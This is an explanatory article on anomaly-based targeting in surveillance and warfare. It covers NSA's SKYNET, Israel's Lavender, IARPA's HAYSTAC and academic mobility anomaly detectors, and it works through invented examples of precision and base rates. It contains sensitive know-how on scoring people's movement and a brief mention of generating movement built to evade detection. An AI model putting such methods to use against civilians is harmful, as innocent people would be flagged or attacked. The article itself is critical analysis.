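# Anomaly-based targeting and harmless unusual behaviour among civilians

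## What is targeting by anomaly, and what counts as harmless novelty?

An internal presentation at the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2012 named Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a probable match in a search for people who travelled and used their phones like Al-Qaeda couriers. Zaidan, who had made a career of interviewing militants, told The Intercept (2015) that he was not a member of Al-Qaeda.

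Targeting by anomaly is a loose name for picking out people for surveillance or attack because their behaviour departs from a learned routine or resembles a pattern that analysts associate with an armed group. The data come from phone records, location tracking and drone video, and usually cover large populations in which almost everybody is a civilian. The two main questions are how these systems handle innocent people who do something unusual, and whether anyone can count how often the systems are wrong. The strongest evidence comes from leaked documents and published doctrine. Accounts from unnamed officers are weaker, and several well-known claims are inferences that outsiders have drawn from both kinds of source.

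### Learning what is normal

Targeting by anomaly relies on a pattern of life, a record of where a person or group usually goes, when, and who they are in contact with. Agencies have tried to build such records for whole populations. *Cloud Developers Exchange July 2011* (2011), a set of slides from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, describes a project to summarise a "Geo Pattern of Life" for every internet identifier, alongside work on discovering targets by their modus operandi.

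Software learns a baseline of normal behaviour from many such records and compares anything new against it. In 2023 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme on this called HAYSTAC. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), the official announcement, describes software that models how populations move and sends alerts when "concerning anomalies emerge". A usable baseline has to be detailed, and IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* lists times of day, days of the week, weeks of the year and different types of people. For example, a street that is empty at 4 a.m. for most of the year may be busy during Ramadan. The research teams work with simulated populations, in which one team hides an activity and others try to find it. IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025) gives the goal as detecting 80% of anomalous activity.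 The evaluation also counts false alarms, but the summary gives no upper limit for them.

For each new observation, the software computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the observation departs from the baseline, and flags any score above a threshold. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice depends on whether a false alarm or a miss is worse. A spam filter should let some junk through rather than lose real mail. A search for terrorists, as *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) points out, has to avoid missing them, so it flags a wide range of people, including innocent ones, and relies on a second step to rule those out.

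Anomaly scores can be high for different reasons. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses the standard division into point, contextual and collective anomalies. A phone call that lasts nine hours is a point anomaly. A bus ride at 3 a.m. is a contextual anomaly if the same ride would be ordinary at noon. A method that checks each value in isolation will miss it, because each value is within its normal range. A collective anomaly is a set of observations that are unusual together, such as twelve strangers switching off their phones within the same minute.

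All of these measure rarity, not danger. Aradau and Blanke (2017) argue in *Governing others* that security agencies' use of the technique has produced a new category, the person as anomaly, distinct from both the enemy and the "risky abnormal". Most of what falls into that category in daily life is benign novelty, meaning behaviour that is new or rare but harmless. Examples include travelling to a funeral in another city, starting a night-shift job and using a borrowed phone.

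Drift is a change in what is normal after the software has learned its baseline. According to *Out of Context* (2026), most detection methods assume that the conditions defining normal behaviour stay the same, but a reliable detector must tell deviations caused by a change of context from events that are abnormal. War can quickly change those conditions. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Any baseline of where those people slept, shopped and telephoned would have been badly out of date within days.

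### Three designs under one name

People use "anomaly detection" for three different designs, and the design determines which innocent people the software flags.

Self-comparison measures a person against their own past. *BeSTAD* (2025), a paper on mobility data, defines individual anomalies this way, as unusual deviations "relative to their own historical patterns". Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026), in *IBAD*, treat an ordinary life as a mixture of a few kinds of day, such as a working day, a school day or a day at home. Switching among familiar kinds of day raises no alarm. The software flags a day that the person's usual mixture cannot explain. One of their examples is a schoolteacher who visits an industrial zone on a workday, with a footnote naming Walter White, the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug manufacturer in the television series *Breaking Bad*. It's a good joke, and also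 a fair picture of the difficulty, because nearly all the teachers who drive to an industrial zone on a Tuesday are collecting a repaired car. (The uses they propose are civilian ones, among them elder care, child safety and fraud detection.)

Population comparison measures a person against everybody else, or everybody of the same type, so someone with a lifelong but uncommon routine stands out. In its purest form, the method would learn only from normal examples. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), written for battery engineers, reserves the term "novelty detection" for this approach and uses "outlier detection" when the training data mix normal and anomalous cases. Phone records from a country at war are always mixed, because nobody can remove the fighters' records first.

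Targeting by resemblance starts from known members of a group and looks for other people like them. Those people need not behave unusually. A man whose weekly routine never varies and matches that of all his neighbours can score high if the known members share that routine.

A lorry driver who has made the same overnight run between two cities for ten years gets a low score from self-comparison. Population comparison flags him every week because most people sleep at home, and resemblance flags him if couriers use the same road. If he breaks a leg and stays indoors for a month, self-comparison flags him and his other two scores drop.

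The evidence on the two best-known systems suggests that they selected people mainly by resemblance. SKYNET, the NSA experiment that produced Zaidan's match, started with "a handful of courier selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) and tested whether analysts could find others that "behave similarly" (NSA slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET*, 2015). Zaidan objected that millions of people live in the cities concerned (The Intercept, *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015).

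The evidence is less direct for Lavender, the Israeli military's tool for scoring residents of Gaza. The military acknowledges only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Human Rights Watch infers the method from a February 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, and believes the officer was describing either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The method was positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on known members of a group and a mass of people whose status is unknown. The "known" members here are people the military suspects.

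Both systems mix kinds of comparison. The SKYNET slides report that couriers travel more often than "typical Pakistani selectors", which is a population comparison. A companion deck with the same main title, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), combines travel profiles with "unusual behavior" such as frequently swapping handsets or powering them down. On the Israeli side, Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, which describes a similar "target machine" and suggests that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating. A new phone or address is a change from a person's own past, so a resemblance system can include self-comparison as one feature. This feature is hard to rely on because, as Human Rights Watch notes, people in conflict zones change numbers and devices in emergencies. In the data, a family that has fled twice may look much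 like a man evading surveillance.

NSA analysts faced a version of this problem. An overview of the agency's software for finding people who travel together, posted online by the civil liberties group ACLU (2013), distinguishes people who merely share a route from groups with a real connection. It also relays a warning against excluding seemingly incidental travellers just because nobody knows of a relationship. Analysts who followed that advice literally would keep the other passengers on a bus in the data until someone could account for them.

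### From flag to strike

A software flag is information that enters near the start of a longer targeting procedure, and is not itself an order to attack. The US military's joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out the stages of that procedure.

Targeting begins with collecting data from sensors and informants. Software or analysts then search the data for people or places that could be attacked, a step called target generation. Someone nominates a candidate for development, and staff open an electronic folder on it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the candidate moves to a candidate target list. The intelligence agencies may then vet it, but this step is optional. The doctrine reserves vetting for candidates at high risk of mischaracterisation, on the ground that vetting everything would overstrain the agencies, and their answers do not restrict the commander's authority to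 engage. The next step is validation, a check against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander approves a prioritised selection from lists of validated targets, and orders then go to the forces, who must still identify each target before engaging it.

For targets that appear at short notice, the doctrine has a faster route than this one, with the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A detection that deserves a closer look counts as an "emerging target". Staff may confirm it, keep watching it, pass it to the slower route, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. If the person flagged is innocent, staff ought to choose one of the last two options. When a single aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, however, the steps can happen almost at once, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

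Different tools feed into different points in this sequence. SKYNET's output went to analysts. The companion deck ends with a human who evaluates and prioritises travel reports, and ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists "analytic triage" as one of the program's three general processes. In Gaza, Human Rights Watch describes Lavender as rating people and a tool called the Gospel as listing buildings, while "Where's Daddy?" notifies operators when a person already marked as a target enters a particular place. An early mistake can therefore affect many later steps. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes such military systems as chains of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws, and warns that people tend to accept the recommendations without corroborating them.

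Commanders stress that a human makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). He says who holds the authority, but not how much checking anyone does in the time that remains.

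The procedure also doesn't settle whether the attacker knows who the person is. A personality strike is an attack on a named, identified person. A signature strike is an attack on people chosen for observed behaviour or characteristics, without knowing who they are. Englund, in *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, gives the examples of carrying weapons at a place that terrorists are known to frequent and communicating with known terrorists. Analysts can choose the targets of a signature strike by watching video, without scoring software, and a high score from software can lead to a personality strike once someone has identified the phone's user. Scholars dispute whether a pattern of life is a reliable basis for targeting. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of US military research funding, points to a growing body of criticism, and to documented killings, that challenge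 its reliability.

### One thousand invented people

Suppose 1,000 people live in a district, 20 of them belong to an armed group, and a system flags 65 people. All the figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the whole population that really belongs to the group sought, is 2%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged people who really belong to the group: 16 out of 65, about 25%. The other 75% or so is the false discovery share, the share of flagged people who are innocent. A spokesman could truthfully announce that the system wrongly flags only one civilian in twenty, and a critic could truthfully answer that three in four of the people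 on its list are civilians. The spokesman could even call it 95% accurate, since it sorts 947 of the 1,000 correctly. (A system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.)

The gap between the two descriptions comes from the base rate. If the district had 2 members instead of 20, the same system would flag about 50 civilians and one or two members, and precision would fall to roughly 3%. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes the same effect in European screening of air passengers, where even a very low false-positive rate flags far more innocent travellers than terrorists.

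Raising the threshold usually improves precision but misses more members. Researchers who want a single figure that doesn't depend on the threshold often report average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds. Random guessing scores about the base rate, which is 0.02 in the first version of the district. A score of 0.10 there would be five times better than guessing but would still give little reason to believe any particular flag.

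All these figures require labels, the recorded answers (militant or civilian) against which people train or check a system. The invented district has perfect labels, which no real district has. In positive-unlabelled learning, only the suspected members have a label, and Human Rights Watch objects that applying the method to a large population relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". To fill in the civilian row in the NSA's courier test, analysts assumed that phones drawn at random in Pakistan were non-targets. That assumption is very probably right for a random phone, because couriers are so rare. It doesn't help with the phones at the top of the list, where somebody has to identify the owner before a flag can count as a hit or a mistake.

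## How does software learn a normal routine and score departures from it?

A phone's location record is a long list of coordinates and times. To compare one day with another, software first has to turn that list into something like a diary: home until eight, work until five, a shop on the way back. Armed forces don't publish how their systems do this. Papers from university groups and contractors describe each step, and some of this work was funded by IARPA, the intelligence research agency that launched HAYSTAC. Any similarity to operational targeting systems is only an inference.

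### From coordinates to a diary

The software first finds stay points, the places where a person stopped for a while. Azarijoo and colleagues did this for Geolife, a set of GPS traces that Microsoft researchers collected between 2007 and 2012, mainly in Beijing. Their software recorded a stay when a person remained within 200 metres for at least 30 minutes. This rule misses a ten-minute stop to drop off a child, and it can merge two errands on the same block into one stay. Azarijoo and colleagues also discarded people with too few records, which left 70 people and 18,739 stays.

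The next step is to label each stay with an activity. Coordinates alone can't distinguish someone who works in an office block from someone who is seeing a dentist there, so the researchers gave a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of the nearby buildings, the time and length of the stay, and the person's earlier visits to the same spot. The model assigned each stay to one of 18 categories, such as home, work, shopping and worship. Its instructions included the rules of thumb that an overnight stay at a residential address is normally home and that long, regular daytime stays elsewhere are normally work. The resulting labels are sensible guesses, but a man who spends every day for a month at his wife's hospital bedside could be recorded as a hospital employee, and every later step would build on that mistake.

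The software divides the day into 96 slots of 15 minutes and assigns one activity to each. A slot is set to "home" unless the record shows something else, so an hour with no data counts as an hour at home, whether the person was asleep or their device had a flat battery.

With simulated data, the same researchers had even less information. They knew only which activities each place allows, so they gave a teacher, a pupil and a parent at the same school the same entry.

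The software builds a baseline from several weeks of these diaries. In the tests on simulated people, it learns from 28 days and then scores the next 28.

### Three ways to score rarity

Suppose the software records two numbers for each day, the time a person left home and the hours they spent away. An isolation forest picks one of the two at random, picks a random cut-off, and splits the days into two groups. It keeps splitting the groups until every day is alone. An ordinary working day resembles many others, so isolating it takes many splits, while a day when the person left at 2 a.m. may be alone after two. The software repeats this with many random sets of splits and gives the highest anomaly scores to the days that needed the fewest on average.

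A one-class method draws the tightest boundary it can around the normal training examples and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. In a neural version, the software learns to place normal examples close to a centre fixed in advance, then scores a new example by its distance from that centre.

Other models work through the diary in order and predict the next visit. One of them, ICAD, predicts what the person will do next, how long the journey will take and when they will leave. A common score for such predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. A visit with a predicted probability of 40% scores 0.9, and one with a predicted probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. Azarijoo and colleagues suspect that ICAD is too sensitive to natural variation, because it detects departures from a person's usual places or times, and people make these constantly.

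None of these methods has an input for the reason behind a visit.

### Daily templates and the KL score

IBAD, which Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi published in 2026, scores whole days to allow for ordinary variety. It first learns a small set of daily templates using latent Dirichlet allocation, a text-analysis technique that finds topics in documents from the words that occur together. IBAD treats each day as a document and each pairing of an activity with a time slot, such as work at 10.15, as a word. Each template gives a probability for every activity in every quarter of an hour.

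The researchers tried this on the 2017 US National Household Travel Survey, in which about 264,000 people each reported a single day. They asked the software for six templates, and it produced these: a nine-to-five working day, a school day, an evening or late-work pattern, a day with midday exercise and recreation (which they think probably belongs to retired people), an afternoon of recreation and socialising typical of weekends, and a day at home. Few real days fit one template exactly, so the software describes each day as a mixture of templates. A working day with an afternoon shopping trip might be 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% at home.

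A neural network then predicts the mixture for a given date from data on the person's earlier days. The anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed mixture and the predicted one. If *p* is the observed share of a template and *q* the predicted share, the score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all templates. It is zero when the two mixtures are identical and has no upper limit.

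The numbers in this example are invented, with three templates for simplicity:

| | Work | Leisure | At home | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from history | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Ordinary day | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | about 0.007 |
| Day at home ill | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | about 2.0 |

On the ordinary day, the terms for slightly less work and slightly more leisure nearly cancel out. On the day of illness, the at-home term is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.2, and the other two terms bring the total down to 2.0, about 300 times the ordinary day's score.

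The score depends on the ratio between what happened and what the history predicted, so the same day can score very differently for different people. Someone who often stays in, with a prediction of (0.50, 0.20, 0.30), would score only about 0.6 for that day of illness. Someone who almost never stays in, with a prediction of (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), would score about 3.3. A threshold of 1.0 would flag only the second person, even though both have the same flu.

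Because IBAD works with activities, a person who visits only familiar places can still get a high anomaly score if the day as a whole is unusual for them. Someone who moves across town but keeps the same job and habits should soon look normal.

Azarijoo and colleagues rank all the days by score and measure how near the top the anomalous ones come, without setting a threshold. Anyone using the method in practice would have to set one, and might well base it on how many flags the staff could review in a day.

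### HAYSTAC

To test a detector, researchers need data showing which days or visits really were anomalous. IARPA says the lack of such data is the main technical challenge for HAYSTAC, which aims to model normal movement finely enough to establish what makes an activity detectable as an anomaly. The programme therefore uses hide-and-seek trials in a simulated city.

Besides the 80% detection goal, IARPA wants the teams that do the hiding to build software that can generate movement that is "only 10% detectable". If a research team can reach that figure, an armed group with similar tools could in principle use them to look normal, while people who aren't trying to hide anything would have no reason to do so.

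IARPA also presents the work as a contribution to privacy. It says that a detailed description of normal movement separates anomalous movement "from that which maintains an expectation of privacy". This wording implies that people who move unusually have less of a claim to be left alone, but the rarity of a movement seems a poor basis for that conclusion.

HAYSTAC is probably in its last phase or has recently finished, but its exact status is unclear. FedTech (2022), a magazine about government technology, reported that the programme was expected to start that October and end in March 2026. However, IARPA did not announce the launch until May 2023, and its 44-month, three-phase plan would run to January 2027 if it began that month. IARPA's programme page lists a current manager and two lead contractors, Deloitte Consulting and Novateur Research Solutions, and has no closing notice. The page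 gives no scores from the trials.

### A simulated Los Angeles

Some of the research that IARPA funded is public, including a benchmark on which outsiders can test their own detectors. *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) simulates eight weeks in the lives of 200,000 Los Angeles residents. Their schedules came from a neural network trained on the same national travel survey that IBAD uses. The researchers planted anomalies only in the last four weeks, in the records of 0.19% of the residents, or about 380 people.

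Some anomalies happen once, such as a visit to a place unlike the person's usual ones, and others recur. One simulated resident normally arrives at an elementary school at about 7:30 a.m. In the altered version, this person leaves home before 2 a.m., spends nearly eleven hours at a place called Silver Screen Sight and Sound, and reaches the school at 2 p.m. The detour recurs at the same time of day. The researchers also label the visits just before and after it as anomalous, because the detour shifted their times.

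In the original tests, three neural detectors were no better than random guessing at picking out altered residents. Their average precision was between 0.0016 and 0.0019, and guessing would score 0.0019. A simple statistical test did much better, at 0.0164. For each place, it takes the difference between a person's visit counts in the two periods and divides it by the square root of the earlier count. A café that goes from four visits to eight scores 2. A place with no earlier visits is treated as having had half a visit, so eight sessions at a new physiotherapy clinic score about 10.6. Each resident's overall score is their highest score for any one place.

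Stanford and colleagues call the result surprising but not unprecedented, citing earlier work in which one line of code matched complex models on popular benchmarks. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the neural detectors came from research on buses and taxis, while the people who designed the visit-rate test had also planted the anomalies. They say the test detects only inserted visits, and they adjusted it to raise the scores of the visits on either side.

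Later detectors have done far better on the same task:

| Detector | Who reported the figure | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 0.0019 |
| Three bus and taxi detectors | Stanford and colleagues | 0.0016–0.0019 |
| BeSTAD, on a sample of 6,000 residents | *BeSTAD* | 0.0096 |
| Visit-rate test | Stanford and colleagues | 0.0164 |
| ICAD | Hsu and colleagues | 0.146 |
| TraXion | Hsu and colleagues | 0.576 |

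The last two figures come from *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026), which also had IARPA funding. During training, the software moves some visits to a random place or shifts their times, and learns to spot the visits it changed. It also learns a profile of each person and can compare a visit with other people's visits to the same place at around the same time. If 0.19% of the residents in this test were altered, as in the original data, the score of 0.576 is about 300 times what guessing would achieve.

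That is real progress, but it is partly due to Hsu and colleagues tuning the software separately for each benchmark, with training exercises "matched to each benchmark's anomaly type". NUMOSIM's anomalies are largely inserted visits and shifted times, and the training exercises used corrupted places and times. An agency looking for an unknown courier network wouldn't have that advantage unless it had a good idea of how the couriers behaved, and then it would be searching by resemblance to that behaviour.

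### IBAD's results

Azarijoo and colleagues thought that NUMOSIM's planted anomalies didn't capture realistic shifts in behaviour, so they made their own with the same simulated residents, replacing one day in each person's test month. The new day came from another person in one version, and from a different part of the same person's week in the other, such as a Sunday in place of a Tuesday. They rejected substitutes that were too similar to the original. This altered 200,000 of the 5.6 million days, about 3.6%.

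IBAD's best average precision was 0.147, for days swapped in from another person, and it fell to 0.055 for days from the same person. The researchers explain that a person's own weekend day still looks like a variation on their routine when it is moved to a weekday. Two much simpler methods beat IBAD on these same-person swaps, with an isolation forest scoring 0.065 and a one-class boundary 0.070. On swaps between people, an older statistical model that treats the day as a chain of hidden states came close to IBAD, at 0.142.

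It isn't clear how far above chance these scores are. If 3.6% of the scored days were altered, random guessing should score about 0.036. But detectors in the same table that ranked altered days no higher than unaltered ones scored only 0.015 to 0.019, which suggests that the altered share was nearer 2%. IBAD's best score is about four times the chance score if the share was 3.6%, and about eight times if it was nearer 2%.

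Average precision can be worked out by reading the list of flags from the top. At each altered day, the reader calculates what share of the entries so far were altered, and average precision is the mean of those shares. At 0.147, roughly 15 entries in 100 are days that the researchers altered, and the other 85 are days they left alone. With same-person swaps, 5 or 6 in 100 are altered days. The share at the top of the list may be higher or lower, since these figures are averages.

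Hsu and colleagues report that TraXion's best F1 score for finding residents with altered records was 0.65. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged residents whose records were altered, with recall, the share of altered residents the software flagged. If the two were equal and the test had 380 altered residents, a list of 380 names would include about 250 of them. The other 130 or so people on the list would have unaltered records, and the software would miss about 130 altered residents.

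Papers in this field also report a more flattering number, the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing. IBAD reaches 0.89 on the swaps between people. But when unaltered days are so much more numerous, even a small share of them with high scores is enough to fill the top of the list. *BeSTAD* reports an AUROC of 0.775 and argues that this shows the method consistently puts the most unusual behaviour at the top. Its average precision of 0.0096 points the other way, at least if "unusual" means what the benchmark labels as anomalous. (With 6,000 residents there were only about a dozen altered people to find, so neither number is very firm.)

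Results on real people are weaker and come from only 70 Geolife volunteers. IBAD's average precision was 0.121 for days swapped in from another person and 0.073 for days swapped in from the same person. At most 70 of the 790 days had been altered. BeSTAD did better on swaps between people, at 0.156. The researchers also tested the six templates from the American survey on the Geolife volunteers. Swaps between people were still detectable, with an AUROC of 0.63, but the AUROC for same-person swaps was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. They attribute this to the survey, which recorded only one day per person, but an agency that learned normal routines in one country and applied them in another might have a similar problem.

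### What counts as a hit

In all these mobility tests, a hit is a record that researchers altered. Stanford and colleagues chose simulation because, they write, labelling anomalies accurately in large real datasets is nearly impossible. In the simulated data, "anomalous" means only that someone edited the record, and no label marks the behaviour as hostile or harmless. One simulated resident spends half the night and all morning at Silver Screen Sight and Sound, but nothing in the data specifies whether this resident is a terrorist or a night-shift shop assistant.

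This also makes the false alarms hard to interpret. *BeSTAD* attributes its low precision to flagging any large change of routine, including changes that the benchmark doesn't label as anomalies. If so, the software worked as intended and those detections were wrongly counted as errors. The explanation is plausible, but it wouldn't help a person who was flagged because a new job or a new baby had changed their routine.

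Hsu and colleagues also ran TraXion, this time without tuning it, on computer login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. A red team (testers who play the part of attackers) had carried out 749 of the 190,944 recorded events, or 0.4%. These events are closer to hostile behaviour because the red team was trying to break in, although the data record logins and not where people go. Average precision for single events was 0.017, about four times better than guessing and not significantly different from that of detectors built for the purpose. For whole user accounts it was 0.24.

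The movement benchmarks contain no attackers, so when IBAD correctly flags a day taken from another person's data, it has detected an ordinary day in that person's life.

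## Why does innocent behaviour look anomalous, and can a detector learn to tolerate it?

An anomaly score measures only how rare a behaviour is, so judging that behaviour hostile requires other information. In *Routine Pattern Discovery and Anomaly Detection in Individual Travel Behavior*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020) cite an earlier study of metro cards whose anomalous users included both homeless people and thieves. Both groups rode back and forth for a long time, so someone keeping warm can look the same as a pickpocket in the card records.

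### Rarity as evidence

Suppose that on a given night one civilian in 1,000 drives out of town at 3 a.m. The drive is rare, so a detector flags it. To judge whether the driver is a fighter, an analyst also needs to know what share of fighters do the same. If it is also one in 1,000, the drive is no evidence either way. If it is one in 20, the drive is 50 times as common among fighters, and the flag is substantial evidence that the driver is one. If commanders keep their fighters indoors at night, the drive suggests that the driver is a civilian.

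Statisticians call the share of fighters who do something, divided by the share of ordinary people who do it, a likelihood ratio. An anomaly detector estimates only the second share. Estimating the first requires evidence about how fighters behave, which no amount of data on the general population will provide.

Computer security researchers met this problem early. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why, after two decades of research, organisations made so little use of software that learns a network's normal traffic and flags departures from it. Most working systems looked instead for known signs of particular attacks. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that ordinary traffic varies so much that something unusual is always happening, and that every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas an online shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book.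 They also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that traffic is unusual and telling the operator what it means. They advised researchers to aim the method at a narrow, well-understood threat and to find out what their software was really detecting, but did not reject the method itself.

A company can at least ask the employee whose account set off the alarm. Security researchers can also test a detector on harmless activity that resembles an attack. The simulated logs in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) include, for example, nightly backups that read large amounts of data and engineers using emergency access to fix a fault. Each look-alike has its own label, so the researchers can trace a false alarm to its cause, but nobody has such labels for real people with phones.

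### Nuisance novelty

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) tried to define which novelties matter. The US military's research agency DARPA and the Army Research Office funded the work. The framework separates the world from what a sensor records of it. A state of the world is novel if it differs from every earlier state by more than a set limit, and an observation is novel if it differs in the same way from every earlier observation. A transmission glitch can therefore make a familiar scene look new, which Boult and colleagues call "faux novelty". They call a real change that the sensor's record doesn't show "imperceptible novelty".

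One way to judge whether a novelty matters is by regret, the amount by which a decision turns out worse than the best available one. A demonstration used CartPole, a standard exercise in which software pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length did not affect the performance of a program that still assumed the old values. A steady sideways force did, so it was the only one of these novelties that called for a response.

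One definition of a "nuisance novelty" is a novelty for which the regret in the world and the regret computed from observations differ significantly. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) defines nuisance novelties more plainly as new things that are irrelevant to the task and that software should tolerate. Its example is a person dancing in a shirt of a colour new to the software, which mistakes the dancing for a new activity.

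A trip to a funeral in another city is the same sort of novelty, but nobody can confirm from a row of coordinates that the traveller is a mourner, whereas anyone who watches the video can confirm that the person is dancing. Boult and colleagues note that only an oracle with access to the true answers could compute regret in the world. For an unknown phone, the agency is still trying to find out the true answer.

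*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposes a way for image detectors to flag new kinds of object while tolerating harmless changes in appearance, by cancelling out the part of the score that reflects only image style. This can work because the object is in the picture. Targeting could borrow only so much from this approach, because a location record may contain nothing that distinguishes a civilian from a fighter on the same road.

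### Where harmless novelty comes from

Illnesses, weddings and funerals are rare for any one person, but in a large population they happen every day. If every adult has four such days a year, about 11,000 people in a city of a million adults are having one on an average day. A wedding also produces a collective anomaly, with dozens of phones from several towns at a house that normally has five.

Some people, such as journalists, medics, aid workers and traders, have no routine to depart from because they go where the news, patients or goods are. Like the lorry driver on his overnight run, they continue to stand out from the population, and only software that compares them with their own varied past can allow for this. Targeting people because they resemble militants is even worse for those whose work involves meeting militants, as Ahmad Zaidan's does.

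In other cases the person has done nothing new, but the record combines two people's behaviour. Sun and colleagues point out that researchers commonly treat each transit card as one traveller and each number plate as one driver, although families share cards and cars. When a cousin borrows the car, the owner's habits appear to have changed. Phones have the same problem, and a second-hand phone can also carry its former owner's history because the handset has its own identifier. Human Rights Watch concludes that a mobile phone "is not a reliable proxy for a human target".

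Gaps in the data can look like behaviour too. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, Gaza's only power station ran out of fuel and stopped, and the fighting damaged the telephone network. Human Rights Watch says this made location estimates from phone masts less accurate, and warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area was empty of civilians. A dead battery can also make an individual look suspicious, because a phone its owner can't charge leaves much the same trace as one that is frequently powered down, which the NSA's slides listed as unusual.

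These causes affect people one at a time, but others change many people's behaviour at once, as when students stop travelling to college in the summer. *Detecting climate adaptation with mobile network data in Bangladesh* examined phone records from before and after Cyclone Mahasen. In four normal weeks, the number of people entering an area almost exactly matched the number leaving it (a correlation of 0.99). Around the storm, some flows became larger than normal or lopsided. The researchers caution that the start of a migration season, a festival or a protest could produce the same imbalance. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) adds that movement data don't reveal intent, so analysts can only assume whether someone was forced to leave home or chose to. Relief workers can accept that uncertainty because sending a few supplies to people who are on holiday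 does no harm.

### What war does to a baseline

The best measurements of drift come from demographers who count people for humanitarian purposes. *Leveraging High-Frequency Digital Data to Analyze Forced Displacement Dynamics* (Darin, Kashyap and Leasure, 2026) estimated daily populations from the audience figures Facebook offered advertisers, and compared Gaza and Ukraine with two countries at peace.

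| | Highest share of people away from their home region | Days on which more than 1.5% moved |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 70% | 71 |
| Ukraine | 22% | 14 |
| Egypt and Jordan | 3% | 0 |

Even in peacetime, the Eid al-Fitr holiday is visible in Egypt's movement figures, though the share of people moving in a day never exceeded 1.4% in either country.

In Gaza, normal life changed several times in a few months. Between 14 October and 20 November 2023, the governorate that contains Gaza City lost 73% of its adult residents. The adult population of Khan Younis, further south, rose from 230,000 before the war to 515,000 on 28 November, then fell back to 224,000 by 20 January. Rafah reached 979,000 adults in early February, six times its pre-war level. During the truce in late November, tens of thousands of people went back north, a movement that had begun three days before the truce.

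Men and women also moved at different times. In the first phase, women led 68% of the movements and men led 5%, and women moved five days earlier on average. During those five days, a man alone in an emptying district was behaving like many other men, but software trained on the behaviour of families in peacetime could not recognise this as normal.

These estimates come from active accounts and count only movement between governorates, so Darin and colleagues think they probably understate displacement. The researchers also had to correct for changes in how people used their phones. The share of residents active on Facebook rose at the start of the war, probably because people urgently needed to communicate, and then fell as the network broke down.

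In Ukraine, civilian movement patterns began to drift before the Russian invasion. Shibuya, Jones and Sekimoto (2024), in *Assessing internal displacement patterns in Ukraine*, used GPS records from 139,761 phone users. Kyiv was already losing people five weeks before the invasion, and in the second week of the invasion it lost 4.3 times as many as in those five weeks combined. The distances people travelled became more varied over the same months, most of all among people from wealthier areas. In the north, 19% of people from wealthier areas moved more than 500 kilometres, compared with 9% from poorer ones. A detector that scores distance would therefore have flagged people from wealthier areas more often, for reasons unrelated to either side's war effort.

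Nobody knows the totals precisely. *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (2025), also based on phone GPS data, estimates that more than 5 million people were away from their home region by April 2022 and about 10 million in late July and August, with many returning in between. Darin and colleagues' peak is 6.45 million, partly because they counted only adults. If careful researchers with large samples differ by several million on how many people moved, an agency can't be very sure what normal movement looked like in any given week.

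### One million residents and an order to leave

Suppose a city has one million residents, 2,000 of them fighters. On an ordinary day, the software flags the 0.1% of residents who score above its anomaly threshold. That is 1,000 people, 100 of them fighters. After an evacuation order, 5% of residents, or 50,000 people, exceed the same threshold. The city still has 2,000 fighters, and the software still flags 100 of them.

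| | Ordinary day | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Residents flagged | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Fighters among them | 100 | 100 |
| Civilians among them | 900 | 49,900 |
| Precision | 10% | 0.2% |

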